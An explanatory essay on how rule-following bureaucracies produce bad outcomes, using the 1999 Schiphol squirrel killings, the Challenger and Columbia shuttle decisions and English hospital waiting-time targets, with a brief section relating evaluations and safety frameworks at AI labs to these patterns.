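# How bureaucracy turns reasonable conduct into bad outcomes, and what this means for AI labs and regulators

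## What bureaucracy is and how following its rules can do harm

Bureaucracy is organisation by written rules, fixed offices, hierarchy, files and division of labour. Governments, large companies, churches and armies all work this way. In everyday speech, people use the word to complain about delay and paperwork, but sociologists and political theorists have made a more serious criticism, that an organisation can do real damage while nearly everyone in it follows the rules and means well. A small, rather grisly Dutch case from 1999 shows how this can happen.

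### The squirrels at Schiphol

On 8 April 1999 a KLM cargo flight from Beijing brought 440 Chinese ground squirrels to Schiphol airport, near Amsterdam, for a buyer in Athens. The Irish Times reported in *440 squirrels destroyed* that the export and health papers did not satisfy the European Union's import rules. The following Monday KLM staff dropped the animals, apparently still alive, into a shredding machine of the kind poultry hatcheries use for unwanted male chicks.

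The import rules had a sensible purpose, to keep out foreign species and the diseases they might carry. But once the squirrels' papers were found to be out of order, every way out was blocked by a rule or a refusal. The squirrels could not travel on to Greece, because it was also in the EU. KLM asked the exporter in Beijing several times to take them back, but according to CBS News' *Outrage Despite KLM Apology*, the exporter refused. The government read the law as ruling out Dutch shelters too. Faber, the state secretary for agriculture, told a parliamentary committee that June that veterinary rules did not allow anyone to move animals whose health papers were out of order. The squirrels could not be quarantined at Schiphol either, because the airport had no unit for it, and she pointed out that EU rules did not require one. Her answers are in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een algemeen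 overleg* (1999), a record from the Dutch lower house.

At the same meeting Passtoors, a liberal MP, complained that the regulations contradicted each other. One required officials to send back any animal that was not allowed into the country, and another required them to quarantine any animal with inadequate papers. A small gap in the papers was enough to leave a consignment stuck.

Powers were also divided. Inspectors of the state veterinary service worked permanently at Schiphol and supervised the import health rules, but they could not investigate offences under the animal welfare law. A second inspectorate had that power, but MPs complained that its plan for 1999 included no initiatives of its own in this field. The ministry ordered the killing, according to KLM, but KLM's cargo staff carried it out, and they had no authority to change the order.

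KLM said it had looked for another home and found none, but the country's only squirrel shelter said nobody had asked. It is hard to tell whether a telephone call would have saved the animals, since by Faber's account the law would have blocked the journey. Yet in November she told parliament that animals refused entry had gone to a state quarantine station at Hoek van Holland, so some journeys must have been possible. In the same exchange, recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Augusteijn-Esser* (1999), another MP said he had heard that the station consisted of two cattle stalls and a single birdcage. If so, it had too little room for 440 squirrels.

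The public found out because about thirty of the animals escaped and ran through the baggage areas and across the runways. KLM apologised within days. It maintained that it had followed the health regulations but conceded "a grave mistake on ethical grounds". A spokeswoman told the New York Times, "We should have been civilly disobedient", a remark reprinted in Animal People's *Airport deaths on purpose* (1999). The company ordered the employee responsible for the slaughter to stay at home while it investigated.

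KLM may have done this before. *Airline killed 440 squirrels in 'giant shredder'* (Finn, 1999) reports a Dutch pet organisation's allegation that airline officials had put some 200 other squirrels, dozens of turtles and numerous birds through the same machine that month. KLM said it used the machine mainly for chicks that had died in transit. If the allegation is right, such killing was routine, and the April case was unusual because people saw it.

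Faber promised a protocol that would settle who was responsible for what, who would pay, and when killing animals was unavoidable. By November KLM had stopped carrying rodents and reptiles, and the inspection services had agreed on how to work together. The quarantine station had still not been built, and Faber thought the airport should organise it.

### Weber's model and its defenders

The standard account of bureaucracy comes from the German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920). His chapter *Bureaucracy*, in *Economy and Society*, describes offices with fixed areas of competence, each with its own duties and a limited power to command. Higher offices supervise lower ones and hear appeals against their decisions. Officials have specialised training, work from written files, give the job their full working capacity, and follow general rules that a newcomer can learn. They keep the office's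 money and business apart from their own. Weber found the same form in ministries and advanced private firms, and thought its character was the same whether the authority was called public or private.

Weber called this an ideal type, a deliberately one-sided construct that scholars can compare with real organisations. *Weberian Bureaucracy* (Sager and Rosser, 2021) stresses that he was neither describing the German administration of his day nor prescribing how an administration should look. Post-war writers on administration still made him the scapegoat for red tape.

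Weber saw great advantages in bureaucracy. It treats people more equally than government by personal favour, where what a subject gets depends on his privileges or connections, because a bureaucratic agency may regulate a matter only through general rules and not by a separate command for each person. It is also more predictable, because officials who act "without regard for persons" (Weber, 1925, *Bureaucracy*) keep love, hatred and everything else that nobody can calculate in advance out of official business. Its officials are more competent, because superiors appoint them for their training, whereas party bosses tend to reward services to the party. They are also loyal to the purpose of the office and not to a master. Weber's model explains rather well why most countries no longer tolerate, for example, an import inspector who approves dangerous consignments because he likes the exporter.

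Paul du Gay, a British scholar of organisations, revived this defence in his book *In Praise of Bureaucracy* (2000). He was writing against managers who wanted civil servants to behave like entrepreneurs, and against moral critics such as Zygmunt Bauman, who held that bureaucracy strips people of conscience. Du Gay argues that an official who sets aside private enthusiasms and gives people he despises the same service as everyone else is following a demanding ethic, one that belongs to the office and that liberal government depends on. This is a problem for the KLM spokeswoman's position, because if cargo staff may disobey a health order on grounds of conscience, staff with worse consciences may do so too. Weber expected an official to protest against an order he thought wrong and then, if the superior insisted, to carry it out.

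### Merton on rules that become ends

The American sociologist Robert K. Merton accepted most of Weber's account and asked what harm bureaucracy does. In a 1940 essay, which he later included in *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1957), he noted that Weber had written almost exclusively about what bureaucracy achieves.

Merton argued that a large organisation works only if its members behave reliably, so that each can count on what the others will do. Reliability needs rules, and rules need discipline. Calculation alone cannot sustain this discipline, so officials must also feel strongly about doing their duty and staying within their authority. Merton thought that organisations instil somewhat more of this feeling than the work strictly needs, much as an engineer designs a bridge to bear more than the expected load. As a result, an official who began by following a rule for the sake of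 its purpose comes to value following it for its own sake. In the phrase Merton quotes, "an instrumental value becomes a terminal value". This is goal displacement. It does no harm while cases resemble those the rule was written for, but when an unusual case arrives, the official applies the rule to the letter and defeats its purpose.

Careers strengthen the effect, because promotion by seniority, pensions and yearly pay rises reward people for conforming and so make them timid. Past success also strengthens it, because skills that once worked can become blind spots when conditions change. Merton calls this "trained incapacity", a term he borrows from Thorstein Veblen. His example is chickens that have learned to come to a bell for food and will come to the same bell to be slaughtered.

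His best example is Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian who piloted Admiral Byrd's flight over the South Pole. Balchen had declared in 1927 that he intended to become an American citizen, which required five years of continuous residence. The expedition took him out of the country. He had sailed under the American flag and lived at the expedition's base, Little America, to which the United States had some claim, but the naturalisation bureau ruled that he had been abroad and did not qualify. The bureau's reason was defensible, because treating Little America as American soil would have meant deciding a territorial question that it had no authority to decide.

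Merton illustrated his argument but measured nothing. Its weakest link is probably the psychological one, because an official may apply a foolish rule without any attachment to it, simply because breaking it would put the job at risk, and an observer would see the same behavior either way. Schiphol fits the end of Merton's chain better than the beginning. There is no sign that anyone at KLM valued import papers for their own sake. The killing served the import rule's purpose, since it kept out whatever diseases the squirrels had, but it defeated other aims of the Dutch government that no one applying the rule had to weigh. The displacement Merton described is easier to see where officials pursue a measured target, such as a hospital waiting time.

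### Many hands, and nobody to ask

In Merton's example, an identifiable official at the naturalisation bureau applied the rule to Balchen and could explain why if pressed, but often there is no such person.

In a 1980 article, the political theorist Dennis Thompson named this difficulty the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to a decision in different ways, it is hard to say who is morally responsible for it, even with complete evidence. Thompson argued that officials answer for an outcome if what they did or failed to do helped cause it, and if they acted neither in excusable ignorance nor under compulsion. It is no excuse that somebody else would have done the same. He rejected simply blaming whoever is at the top, who may have known nothing, or blaming the organisation as a whole, which in practice lets every individual go. By his test, several people at Schiphol share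 responsibility, including whoever gave the order without asking where else the animals might go and whoever kept the machine ready, though each share looks small compared with the result.

In *The Unaccountability Machine*, the British economics writer Dan Davies uses the term "accountability sink" for an arrangement in which a rule or procedure makes a decision, so that nobody within reach can change it or answer for it. To work, the sink "has to break a link", he writes in a passage quoted in Working Library's *Accountability sinks*, so that what the affected person says does not affect how the system operates. The same page gives the example of a hotel company manager who cuts the cleaning staff to improve a balance sheet. Months later, a guest arrives to find the room not ready. The clerk can offer a voucher but not a room, and the guest has no way to complain to the manager. Under what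 Davies calls the fundamental law of accountability, people can be accountable for a decision exactly to the extent that they can change it. He would therefore excuse the clerk completely. Thompson might not excuse a clerk who had noticed the pattern and never mentioned it to anyone.

KLM's management said that the employees in the squirrel case had acted "formally correctly" but had made an "assessment mistake". In his book, Davies infers that the only safeguard was a vague hope that workers in a shed would defy the government if an order looked bad enough. He doubts that anybody had told the workers this was expected of them. He also doubts that people who follow orders ninety-nine times can suddenly use their own judgement the hundredth time. This seems a better objection to relying on civil disobedience for safety than any appeal to the dignity of office.

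In a 2025 essay, the software engineer Martin Sustrik broadened Davies's term. He describes a credit company whose cards had room for only 24 characters. When staff noticed that some applicants had longer names, the business team decided that rejecting them was cheaper than redesigning the card. The applicants never learned why they were rejected. Sustrik thinks the same thing can happen even between a couple who take weekly turns at the dishes. If one of them falls ill, the dishes pile up and neither is to blame. He grants that formal processes save effort, make flying safer through checklists, and preserve the lessons of old mistakes, but he regards them as fundamentally a technique for managing blame.

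Sustrik also claims that some accountability sinks are useful. Academic tenure lets a scholar follow an odd idea without justifying it to administrators. Google's engineers write "blameless" reports on outages, which assume that everyone meant well, because people who fear punishment hide things. In 1991 Robin Lee Wascher, an air traffic controller in Los Angeles, cleared an airliner to land on a runway where she had left a smaller plane waiting, and 35 people died. She went back to the tower and told her supervisor what she believed had happened. Nobody punished her, and attention could turn to the controllers' working conditions. Sustrik also praises a doctor in Las Vegas who handed triage to a nurse after the mass shooting of October 2017, although by the textbook the most experienced doctor should do it. He also cites Boris Johnson, who early in the pandemic, by his adviser's account,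 took personal legal responsibility for ignoring the usual rules so that planes could fetch protective equipment from China.

Readers of the essay objected that several of these examples point the other way, because the doctor and the prime minister broke procedure and took responsibility themselves, which nobody does in a sink. They are right. Sustrik treats protection from punishment and insulation from feedback as one thing, but one can exist without the other. A blameless report protects the engineer and also informs people who can fix the system, so it is hardly a sink by Davies's definition. At Schiphol, an employee was sent home despite the lack of feedback in the system, which lasted until the squirrels got loose.

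### What counts as a case

Bureaucracy is a useful explanation when most of the people involved followed the procedures that governed them, their conduct was defensible given what they knew at the time, and the result was bad by the organisation's own aims, not just by an outsider's. The word would explain nothing if it were applied to every institutional disaster.

This excludes malice, incompetence and deliberate calculation. An official who uses the rules as cover for a grudge is malicious, even if the paperwork is in order. An inspector who cannot read a health certificate is incompetent, and the remedy is training or another inspector. A firm that keeps a cheaper part because a safer one would cost more than the damages it expects to pay may do something dreadful, but its procedures have produced what its managers wanted.

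Schiphol meets this test, but imperfectly. KLM and the ministry could both point to rules. The Labour MP Swildens-Rozendaal reminded the committee that Dutch policy put repatriation first, long-term shelter second and killing last, so the outcome was bad by the government's own standards. It is less clear that everyone's conduct was defensible. KLM's spokesman insisted that the shredder was the most humane method available, but somebody could have thought to call the squirrel shelter without the benefit of hindsight.

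Hindsight can still mislead investigators. In experiments Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, people who knew how a historical episode had ended rated that ending as more likely than people who did not know, and tended to believe they would have seen it coming. Investigators also know the outcome before they read the records. A memo that now looks like a plain warning may have been one of hundreds. Before the Challenger launch of 1986, engineers had come to accept a fault as normal because earlier flights had survived it, which looks scandalous only to someone who knows that Challenger was lost.

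Looking only at failures also misleads because a disaster can show how a mechanism works, but not how often it operates or how much harm the same rules prevented in the cases nobody wrote about. Faber told parliament that importers presented almost 3,000 consignments of live animals for inspection in the first half of 1999, of which inspectors held 76 and refused ten. Even good figures are hard to interpret. From August to October, importers presented 818 consignments, and inspectors held 24 and refused no commercial ones. Faber took this as a sign that the new agreements were working, but Augusteijn-Esser, the MP who had asked the question, wondered whether inspectors had stopped refusing animals because they had nowhere to put them.

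### Labs, evaluations and safety frameworks

Since Weber's model covers private firms, it covers the companies that build advanced artificial intelligence, even though they are young. Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves, such as whether it can help someone break into a computer network or whether it flatters its users. A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which capabilities call for which safeguards. The lab typically commits to evaluating a model at set points and adding protections if the results cross a threshold. An evaluation report can then work much like the health certificate at Schiphol, in that someone checks a document and a rule that other people wrote earlier determines what should happen next.

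## The Challenger launch decision of 1986

The space shuttle Challenger lifted off from the Kennedy Space Center in Florida on the morning of 28 January 1986 and broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in the right-hand booster rocket, past two rubber rings that should have sealed it. NASA had known for more than four years that gas was damaging these rings. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had argued for a delay the night before the launch.

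The Challenger launch decision is unusually well documented. In 1986 the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, better known as the Rogers Commission, published memos, charts and testimony. Most later accounts draw on these, including accounts that disagree with the commission's conclusions.

### The joint and the readiness reviews

Thiokol built each booster in segments, which workers stacked at the launch site. At each "field joint" between segments, the rim of one steel case slotted into a groove in the next. Two O-rings, thin loops of rubber, ran around the joint one behind the other, with putty to shield them from the burning fuel. At ignition, gas pressure was meant to push the primary ring into the gap and seal it. The secondary ring was a backup. Neither Thiokol nor NASA expected hot gas to touch either ring.

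In 1977 engineers pumped a case full of water and found that the joint opened under pressure, although Thiokol's analysis had predicted that it would close. The opening loosened the squeeze on the rings just after ignition, when they had to seal. Thiokol thought this would cause no significant problems. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable". He then drafted two memos, which his branch chief signed. The first warned of catastrophic failure. The Commission found no reply to either memo.

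NASA had an elaborate procedure for catching problems of this kind. Before each flight, the contractors certified in writing that their parts were ready. Project managers at the NASA centres (Level III) reviewed the certificates, then the shuttle programme manager in Houston (Level II), and finally headquarters (Level I). At these reviews, engineers had to explain anything unexpected on earlier flights and justify flying anyway.

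NASA also kept a separate list that ranked components by what would happen if they failed. In 1980 it put the joint in category 1R, which meant that a failure could destroy the shuttle but that there was a backup. In December 1982, after more tests, Marshall accepted Ray's view of the secondary ring and moved the joint to category 1, which meant that there was no backup. The shuttle's requirements included backups, so the programme now needed a waiver. Officials signed one in March 1983, less than a week before the next flight. Several of them still believed that the secondary ring would work in all but the worst cases, and some documents at Thiokol and Marshall still listed the joint as 1R long afterwards.

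### How the damage became acceptable

On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, gas burned 0.053 inches into a primary O-ring, the deepest erosion found in a field joint before the accident. Nobody raised it at the headquarters review for the next flight, and Marshall did not give it a tracking number, although it gave them to other anomalies.

After a flight in February 1984 came back with erosion in two joints, Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of rubber. In the laboratory, a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed, which left a margin of about five per cent. Marshall's problem report concluded that the erosion was no constraint on future launches, and headquarters approved the next flight on the understanding that some erosion might occur. The engineering reasoning was respectable, but it replaced the original standard of no damage with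 one that allowed damage below a calculated maximum.

NASA's leak test, meant as a precaution, was meanwhile making the damage more frequent. Technicians tested each joint by pumping air between the two rings. Because the putty could hide a leak, Thiokol recommended a higher test pressure and NASA agreed. The higher pressure blew holes in the putty, and the holes focused hot gas onto the rings. In the nozzle joints, lower down the booster, 12 per cent of flights had shown damage when the test pressure was 50 pounds per square inch, compared with 56 per cent at 100 pounds and 88 per cent at 200 pounds. Managers at both NASA and Thiokol knew about the effect and accepted it to get a reliable test.

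In January 1985 a shuttle flew with its O-rings at 53°F (12°C), the coldest launch so far. Soot got past the primary rings in two field joints, and heat reached a secondary ring for the first time. Thiokol told Marshall that low temperature had made this more likely and that the next flight might behave the same way. It still called the condition "not desirable" but "acceptable". The analysis for Marshall's project review was 18 pages long. By the time it reached headquarters, it was a one-page chart that did not mention temperature.

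Three months later a primary ring in a nozzle joint failed to seal at all. It eroded by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and the gas began to erode the secondary ring, which held. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying until engineers had solved the problem or justified going ahead. He then waived it for six flights in a row. He reasoned that the ring must have been faulty from the start and that a leak test at too low a pressure had missed the fault, so testing at 200 pounds per square inch would prevent another failure. Nobody told the headquarters review that the erosion had far exceeded the prediction.

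Some people at Thiokol were very worried by then. In July 1985 the engineer Roger Boisjoly wrote to his vice president that a similar failure in a field joint would be "a catastrophe of the highest order". The company set up a task force, but in October Robert Ebeling, one of its managers, began a report with the word "HELP!" and complained that the team was producing more instructional paperwork than engineering data. In December Marshall wanted old problems closed, and Brian Russell of Thiokol asked for this one to be closed although his team had not fixed it. When Rogers asked him why, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy testified that he rejected the request, but the staff who kept the tracking system marked the problem closed anyway, five days before the launch.

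Most of this was within the rules, since waivers and written reasons for accepting a risk were part of the procedure. There were lapses, such as the failure to report this launch constraint to Level II, which NASA required of project managers. But Arnold Aldrich, the Level II manager, told the Commission he had gone back through the files and found that the booster project had not classed O-ring erosion as an anomaly. The procedure for reporting anomalies therefore did not apply to it.

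### The night of 27 January

NASA called off a launch on 27 January because of crosswinds and rescheduled it for 9.38 the next morning. Forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at that hour. When Ebeling heard this at Thiokol's plant in Utah, he gathered the engineers, whose tests the year before gave them reason to be alarmed. They had squeezed an O-ring between metal plates and then moved the plates apart, as the joint would move at ignition. At 100°F the rubber kept up with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when they stopped the test after ten minutes. Thiokol trusted the secondary ring to seal only during the first 0.17 seconds after ignition.

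At 8.45 that evening Thiokol's people in Utah joined a teleconference with NASA managers at Marshall and Kennedy. Boisjoly explained that cold rubber would seal slowly, and he later compared it to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F.

NASA's managers disliked Thiokol's recommendation not to launch. Someone pointed out that soot had also got past an O-ring on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that he had inspected the hardware from both flights and that the cold flight was much worse, but he could not quantify his concern when the managers asked him to. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" at the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch criterion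 the night before a launch, and also asked whether NASA would have to wait until April. Joseph Kilminster, who ran the booster programme at Thiokol, asked for five minutes to talk privately.

The break lasted about half an hour. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson went through the argument again with a sketch and photographs, and stopped when they saw that they were not persuading anyone. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, said a management decision was necessary and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund, Kilminster and a fourth manager then decided among themselves. They reasoned that a primary ring could lose three times as much rubber as in the worst case so far and still seal, and that the secondary ring would be in position if the primary ring failed. NASA had officially stopped counting on that backup three years earlier.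 Kilminster read out the new recommendation, to launch, and no one spoke when a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed.

Lund's explanation of why he changed his mind is probably the most important testimony in the inquiry. In his experience, Marshall had always made Thiokol prove that it was ready to fly. That night, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and he noticed the reversal only days later. Richard Feynman, the physicist on the Commission, pointed out that Boisjoly could not have proved that all the seals would fail, because even on Challenger five of the six field joints held. When the evidence is thin, the outcome depends largely on which side has to prove its case.

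At Kennedy, Thiokol's Allan McDonald kept arguing during the break. He understood that the motor had been through qualification tests only down to 40°F. Mulloy replied that the 40 degrees referred to the average temperature of the propellant, which was a satisfactory 55. McDonald told him this was asinine, because such a large mass of fuel would cool by only a few degrees even after hours at 100 below zero. Mulloy's reply is a clear example of Merton's goal displacement.

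At about 11.30 Mulloy telephoned Aldrich to warn him that the booster recovery ships were in heavy seas and that NASA might lose some parachutes. The written launch criteria covered weather in the recovery area but not the temperature of the joints, and Mulloy did not mention the two-hour argument he had just had about them. William Lucas, the director of Marshall, heard at five in the morning that Thiokol had raised a concern and that the parties had resolved it. He did not pass this on either, and told the inquiry that the "reporting chain" did not require him to (Los Angeles Times, *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*, February 1986). Neither Aldrich nor Jesse Moore, the headquarters official in charge, knew of Thiokol's objections. The launch director did not know either, and testified that he would not have launched if he had. The Commission found that nobody had thought of inviting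 a safety engineer to the teleconference.

### What the temperature record showed

The managers on the teleconference looked only at the flights with ring damage and asked whether the cold ones stood out. Seven flights had come back with damage in a field joint, at 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. This list omits the flights without damage, which hold nearly all the information about the effect of temperature. The seven figures alone show very little, and a reasonable person looking at them could have told Boisjoly that temperature did not matter. The table uses the flight records that the Commission published.

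| | Flights at 63°F or below | Flights at 66°F or above |
|---|---|---|
| Damage in a field joint | 4 of 4 | 3 of 19 |
| The same, counting only flights after the leak-test pressure rose to 200 pounds | 4 of 4 | 2 of 11 |
| Damage in a field joint or a nozzle joint | 4 of 4 | 10 of 19 |

The Commission counted twenty warm flights, but one of them, in 1982, lost its boosters at sea before anyone could inspect them, which leaves nineteen to compare with the four coldest. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven with damaged field joints would be about one in 250. The higher test pressure probably doesn't explain the pattern. All the cold flights came after it was introduced, but even among those later flights the chance is only about one in ninety. The pattern is much weaker if nozzle joints are included, because the chance then rises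 to about one in nine. Perhaps nobody noticed the pattern because engineers had read about damaged nozzle joints at every temperature and so had little reason to suspect the cold.

No one at NASA or Thiokol had done this analysis, including the engineers who opposed the launch. It would have greatly strengthened their case but not proved it, because the joint was at about 31°F at liftoff, 22 degrees colder than on any earlier flight, and none of the earlier damage had led to disaster.

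### Gamble, breakdown or routine

The Commission blamed a flawed decision process. The officials who gave the final approval did not know about the joint's recent history or the engineers' objections, and would probably have refused if they had. Marshall's managers tended to contain problems rather than report them upwards, and Thiokol's management had reversed its position "to accommodate a major customer". The facts support this account, but it does not explain why flights continued after August 1985, when Thiokol and Marshall briefed NASA headquarters on every case of erosion up to then. According to the Commission, the briefing was detailed enough to require corrective action before the next flight, but it ended with the advice that it was safe to continue flying. Better communication would not have helped much if the recipients judged the information the same way as the senders.

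A harsher view is that the managers knew the danger and gambled. *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall centre, says some accounts treated the launch as little short of a crime. Feynman compared the flights to Russian roulette, because each successful flight became a reason to lower the standard a little. The managers had motives to take the risk. NASA wanted to keep to its schedule, and Thiokol had a contract worth an estimated $800 million, which Boisjoly had warned it might lose.

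The American sociologist Diane Vaughan rejected this view in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), after years of archival research. She argued that the managers had not broken the rules to keep to the schedule. Much that looked like misconduct, such as the waivers, followed NASA's rules, a finding quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. Her explanation has three parts. The best known is the normalisation of deviance, in which people come to accept a known departure from what they expected as normal because nothing has yet gone wrong. Each review of the O-rings started from the previous review's conclusion. The second is production pressure, the influence of schedules, budgets and competition on safety decisions, which made it natural to keep flying while engineers worked on a repair. The third is structural secrecy, in which the division of labour and the reporting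 lines keep information from those who need it without anyone hiding it. This explains how 18 pages shrank to one. In a later chapter, *System Effects*, she stressed that anomalies were normal on the shuttle, so O-ring erosion did not stand out and each decision to fly made sense to those who took it.

The evidence from the years before the launch favours Vaughan's account. Managers hiding a gamble would probably not have documented it so thoroughly or imposed a launch constraint on themselves. NASA also grounded the shuttle, sometimes for months, over other faults it considered dangerous. Mulloy's call to Aldrich about the parachutes also fits her account, because he reported a minor matter that had a written criterion and left out a grave one that had none.

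Her account fits the last night less well. Thiokol's engineers had not normalised the risk by then. They objected strongly, and four managers overruled them after Marshall, an important customer, had expressed its displeasure. Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale, complained in 1999 that Vaughan had used culture to explain what was really a matter of power, and he seems to be right about the half-hour in Utah. Mason and his colleagues found it easier to doubt their engineers than to disappoint Marshall, which would be enough to explain their decision even if none of them believed that the shuttle was likely to explode.

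### Columbia and the reforms

NASA redesigned the joint and reorganised its safety staff. On 1 February 2003 it lost a second shuttle, Columbia, with another crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had broken off the fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing, and the damaged wing failed on re-entry. The shuttle's designers had not expected foam to break off, but it had done so on many flights, and NASA had come to treat the damage as a maintenance problem.

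The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concluded that the causes of the institutional failure behind Challenger "have not been fixed". NASA had made many of the changes the Rogers Commission asked for, but later managers undid them. Under pressure to save money, they moved more work to contractors and cut the staff who oversaw it. One reform even helped to hide the problem. After Challenger, NASA had begun to sort anomalies into "out-of-family" events, which were new and deserved attention, and "in-family" events, which lay within past experience. Foam counted as in-family. When a large piece hit one of the boosters in October 2002, managers gave the event a lower status than earlier strikes and twice postponed the deadline for dealing with it, until after Columbia's flight.

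The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also disputed Feynman's comparison to Russian roulette, because a player knows that the next shot may kill him, whereas NASA's managers thought they were dealing with a minor problem that somebody was already repairing. This argument resembles Vaughan's. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a NASA history volume, reports that she largely wrote that chapter, so the Board's agreement with her is not independent confirmation. The chapter also wrongly states that NASA moved the O-ring joint from category 1 to category 1R. Still, the cuts in oversight and the lowered status of the foam strike are documented, whether or not her theory is right. The Board did not expect its own effect to last either, and warned that the vigilance that follows an accident "will inevitably dissipate over time".

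### Can better organisation prevent such accidents?

Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that accidents cannot be fully prevented in some systems. These systems are complex, so small faults can combine in ways that nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so one fault leads to the next before anyone can step in. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) summarises his view as being that failure is simply one of the things such a system can do. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add parts that can interact. The shuttle's leak test, for example, checked the seals but damaged the putty that protected them. Perrow did not regard Challenger itself as a normal accident, however, because a single component failed in a way that engineers had predicted, and managers had overruled them.

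In the 1980s a group at Berkeley that included Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin took the opposite approach and studied organisations that seemed to run dangerous technology with remarkably few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They found that these organisations had leaders who put safety first, plenty of backup and constant training, and that in an emergency they let the person who knew most take charge, whatever their rank. Critics replied that these organisations might have been lucky or had simpler tasks than NASA.

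In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories on the American nuclear arsenal. This case should have favored the Berkeley group's theory, because the arsenal had never produced an accidental nuclear explosion, but the archives contained a disturbing number of near misses. One night during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the alarm for sabotage. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the signal for war instead, and pilots in fighters with nuclear weapons were preparing to take off when an officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

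Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the evidence better. Backups had caused some of the incidents, and the services had often learned little because they had reasons to play down their mistakes. Defenders of the Berkeley view could reply that somebody did stop the planes. This is a real difficulty with the test, because either side can cite a near miss as evidence, whether as an accident that almost happened or as one that was avoided. But Challenger supports Sagan's point that a backup can make people careless about the thing it backs up. For years managers tolerated damage to the primary ring partly because they trusted the secondary one.

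### How far the pattern reaches

Vaughan's phrase is now used well beyond NASA. *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) covers 33 papers on the subject, found by searching four databases, that dealt with safety in high-risk industries. Fourteen were about healthcare, nine about energy, chemicals and similar industries, and the rest about aviation, railways, firefighting and other fields. Production pressure came up in most sectors, and in 11 of the 14 healthcare papers. In one railway study, drivers under pressure to be punctual had gradually changed how they interpreted signals so that trains could move faster, which made them more likely to pass a signal set to stop.

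In many of these examples, such as the railway drivers and the firefighters who skip safety checks before entering a building, people break a procedure and get used to breaking it. Enforcing the rules may well stop the firefighters, but it would have done little about Challenger's O-rings, because NASA's managers followed their procedure and changed what counted as safe under it.

The review also cannot show how common the pattern is or how often it ends badly. Most of the papers were conceptual articles or relied on second-hand data, only one person coded them, and Sedlar and colleagues did not assess their quality with a formal tool. They say that nobody has tested their model. Nor does the review compare organisations that came to harm with others that rightly relaxed a standard because it was too strict. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues,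 2026), which applies Vaughan's theory to AI labs, still cites the review as consistent evidence of these dynamics in every sector the reviewers examined. The reviewers were almost bound to find this, because they searched for papers that used the concept and left out those that did not.

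## Waiting-time targets in English hospitals

English hospital targets allow comparisons that a single case like the Challenger launch does not. During the 2000s the government held hundreds of organisations to the same few targets, while Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland ran similar services with much weaker enforcement. Researchers who compared them found large improvements and a good deal of cheating, often in the same places.

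### Star ratings and the threat of dismissal

The National Health Service (NHS) is funded by taxes and delivers care through local organisations called trusts. Long waits had been normal for forty years when Tony Blair's government set out to shorten them. From 2001 to 2005, the government published annual ratings of zero to three stars, first for hospital trusts and eventually for all trusts. Each rating combined about 50 measures but depended largely on a few "key targets", most of them about waiting.

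One key target required emergency departments, known in Britain as accident and emergency (A&E), to admit, transfer or discharge patients within four hours of arrival. The required share was 98 per cent from 2004 and later 95 per cent, according to *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. Ambulance services had to reach 75 per cent of "category A" calls, which might be immediately life-threatening, within eight minutes. An ambulance trust that managed less than 65 per cent got no stars.

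*Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) shows that managers had good reason to care about their hospitals' star ratings. In 2001 the health secretary called the twelve hospitals with no stars the "dirty dozen", and six of their chief executives lost their jobs. In 2004 the Sun, a newspaper that sold over three million copies, gave two pages to the bosses of nine such hospitals under the headline "You make us sick!" Nurses at one of the failing hospitals demanded changing rooms because people accosted them in the street when they wore their uniforms. Trusts with three stars received praise and more freedom from oversight.

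Public shame may have mattered as much as the sackings. In an experiment with 24 hospitals in Wisconsin, the researcher Judith Hibbard and her colleagues published a quality ranking of one group, sent a second group its results privately and gave a third group nothing. The hospitals in the published ranking did significantly more to improve. The poor performers among them lost no patients because of the ranking, but their managers were worried about their reputations.

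### What improved

Waits fell quickly. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006), the best-known study of the regime, reports that the share of patients spending more than four hours in A&E fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent in the spring of 2004, although more people were coming. The study calls the regime "targets and terror" and likens it to Soviet planning. Waits for planned treatment fell too. By March 2003 hospitals in England reported almost nobody waiting more than a year for admission, compared with 10 per cent of the waiting list in Scotland, 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland.

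The ambulance figures are more revealing because some standards counted heavily towards a trust's star rating and others hardly counted. Ambulance trusts first received star ratings in 2002, and the table uses Bevan and Hamblin's data from before and after the change.

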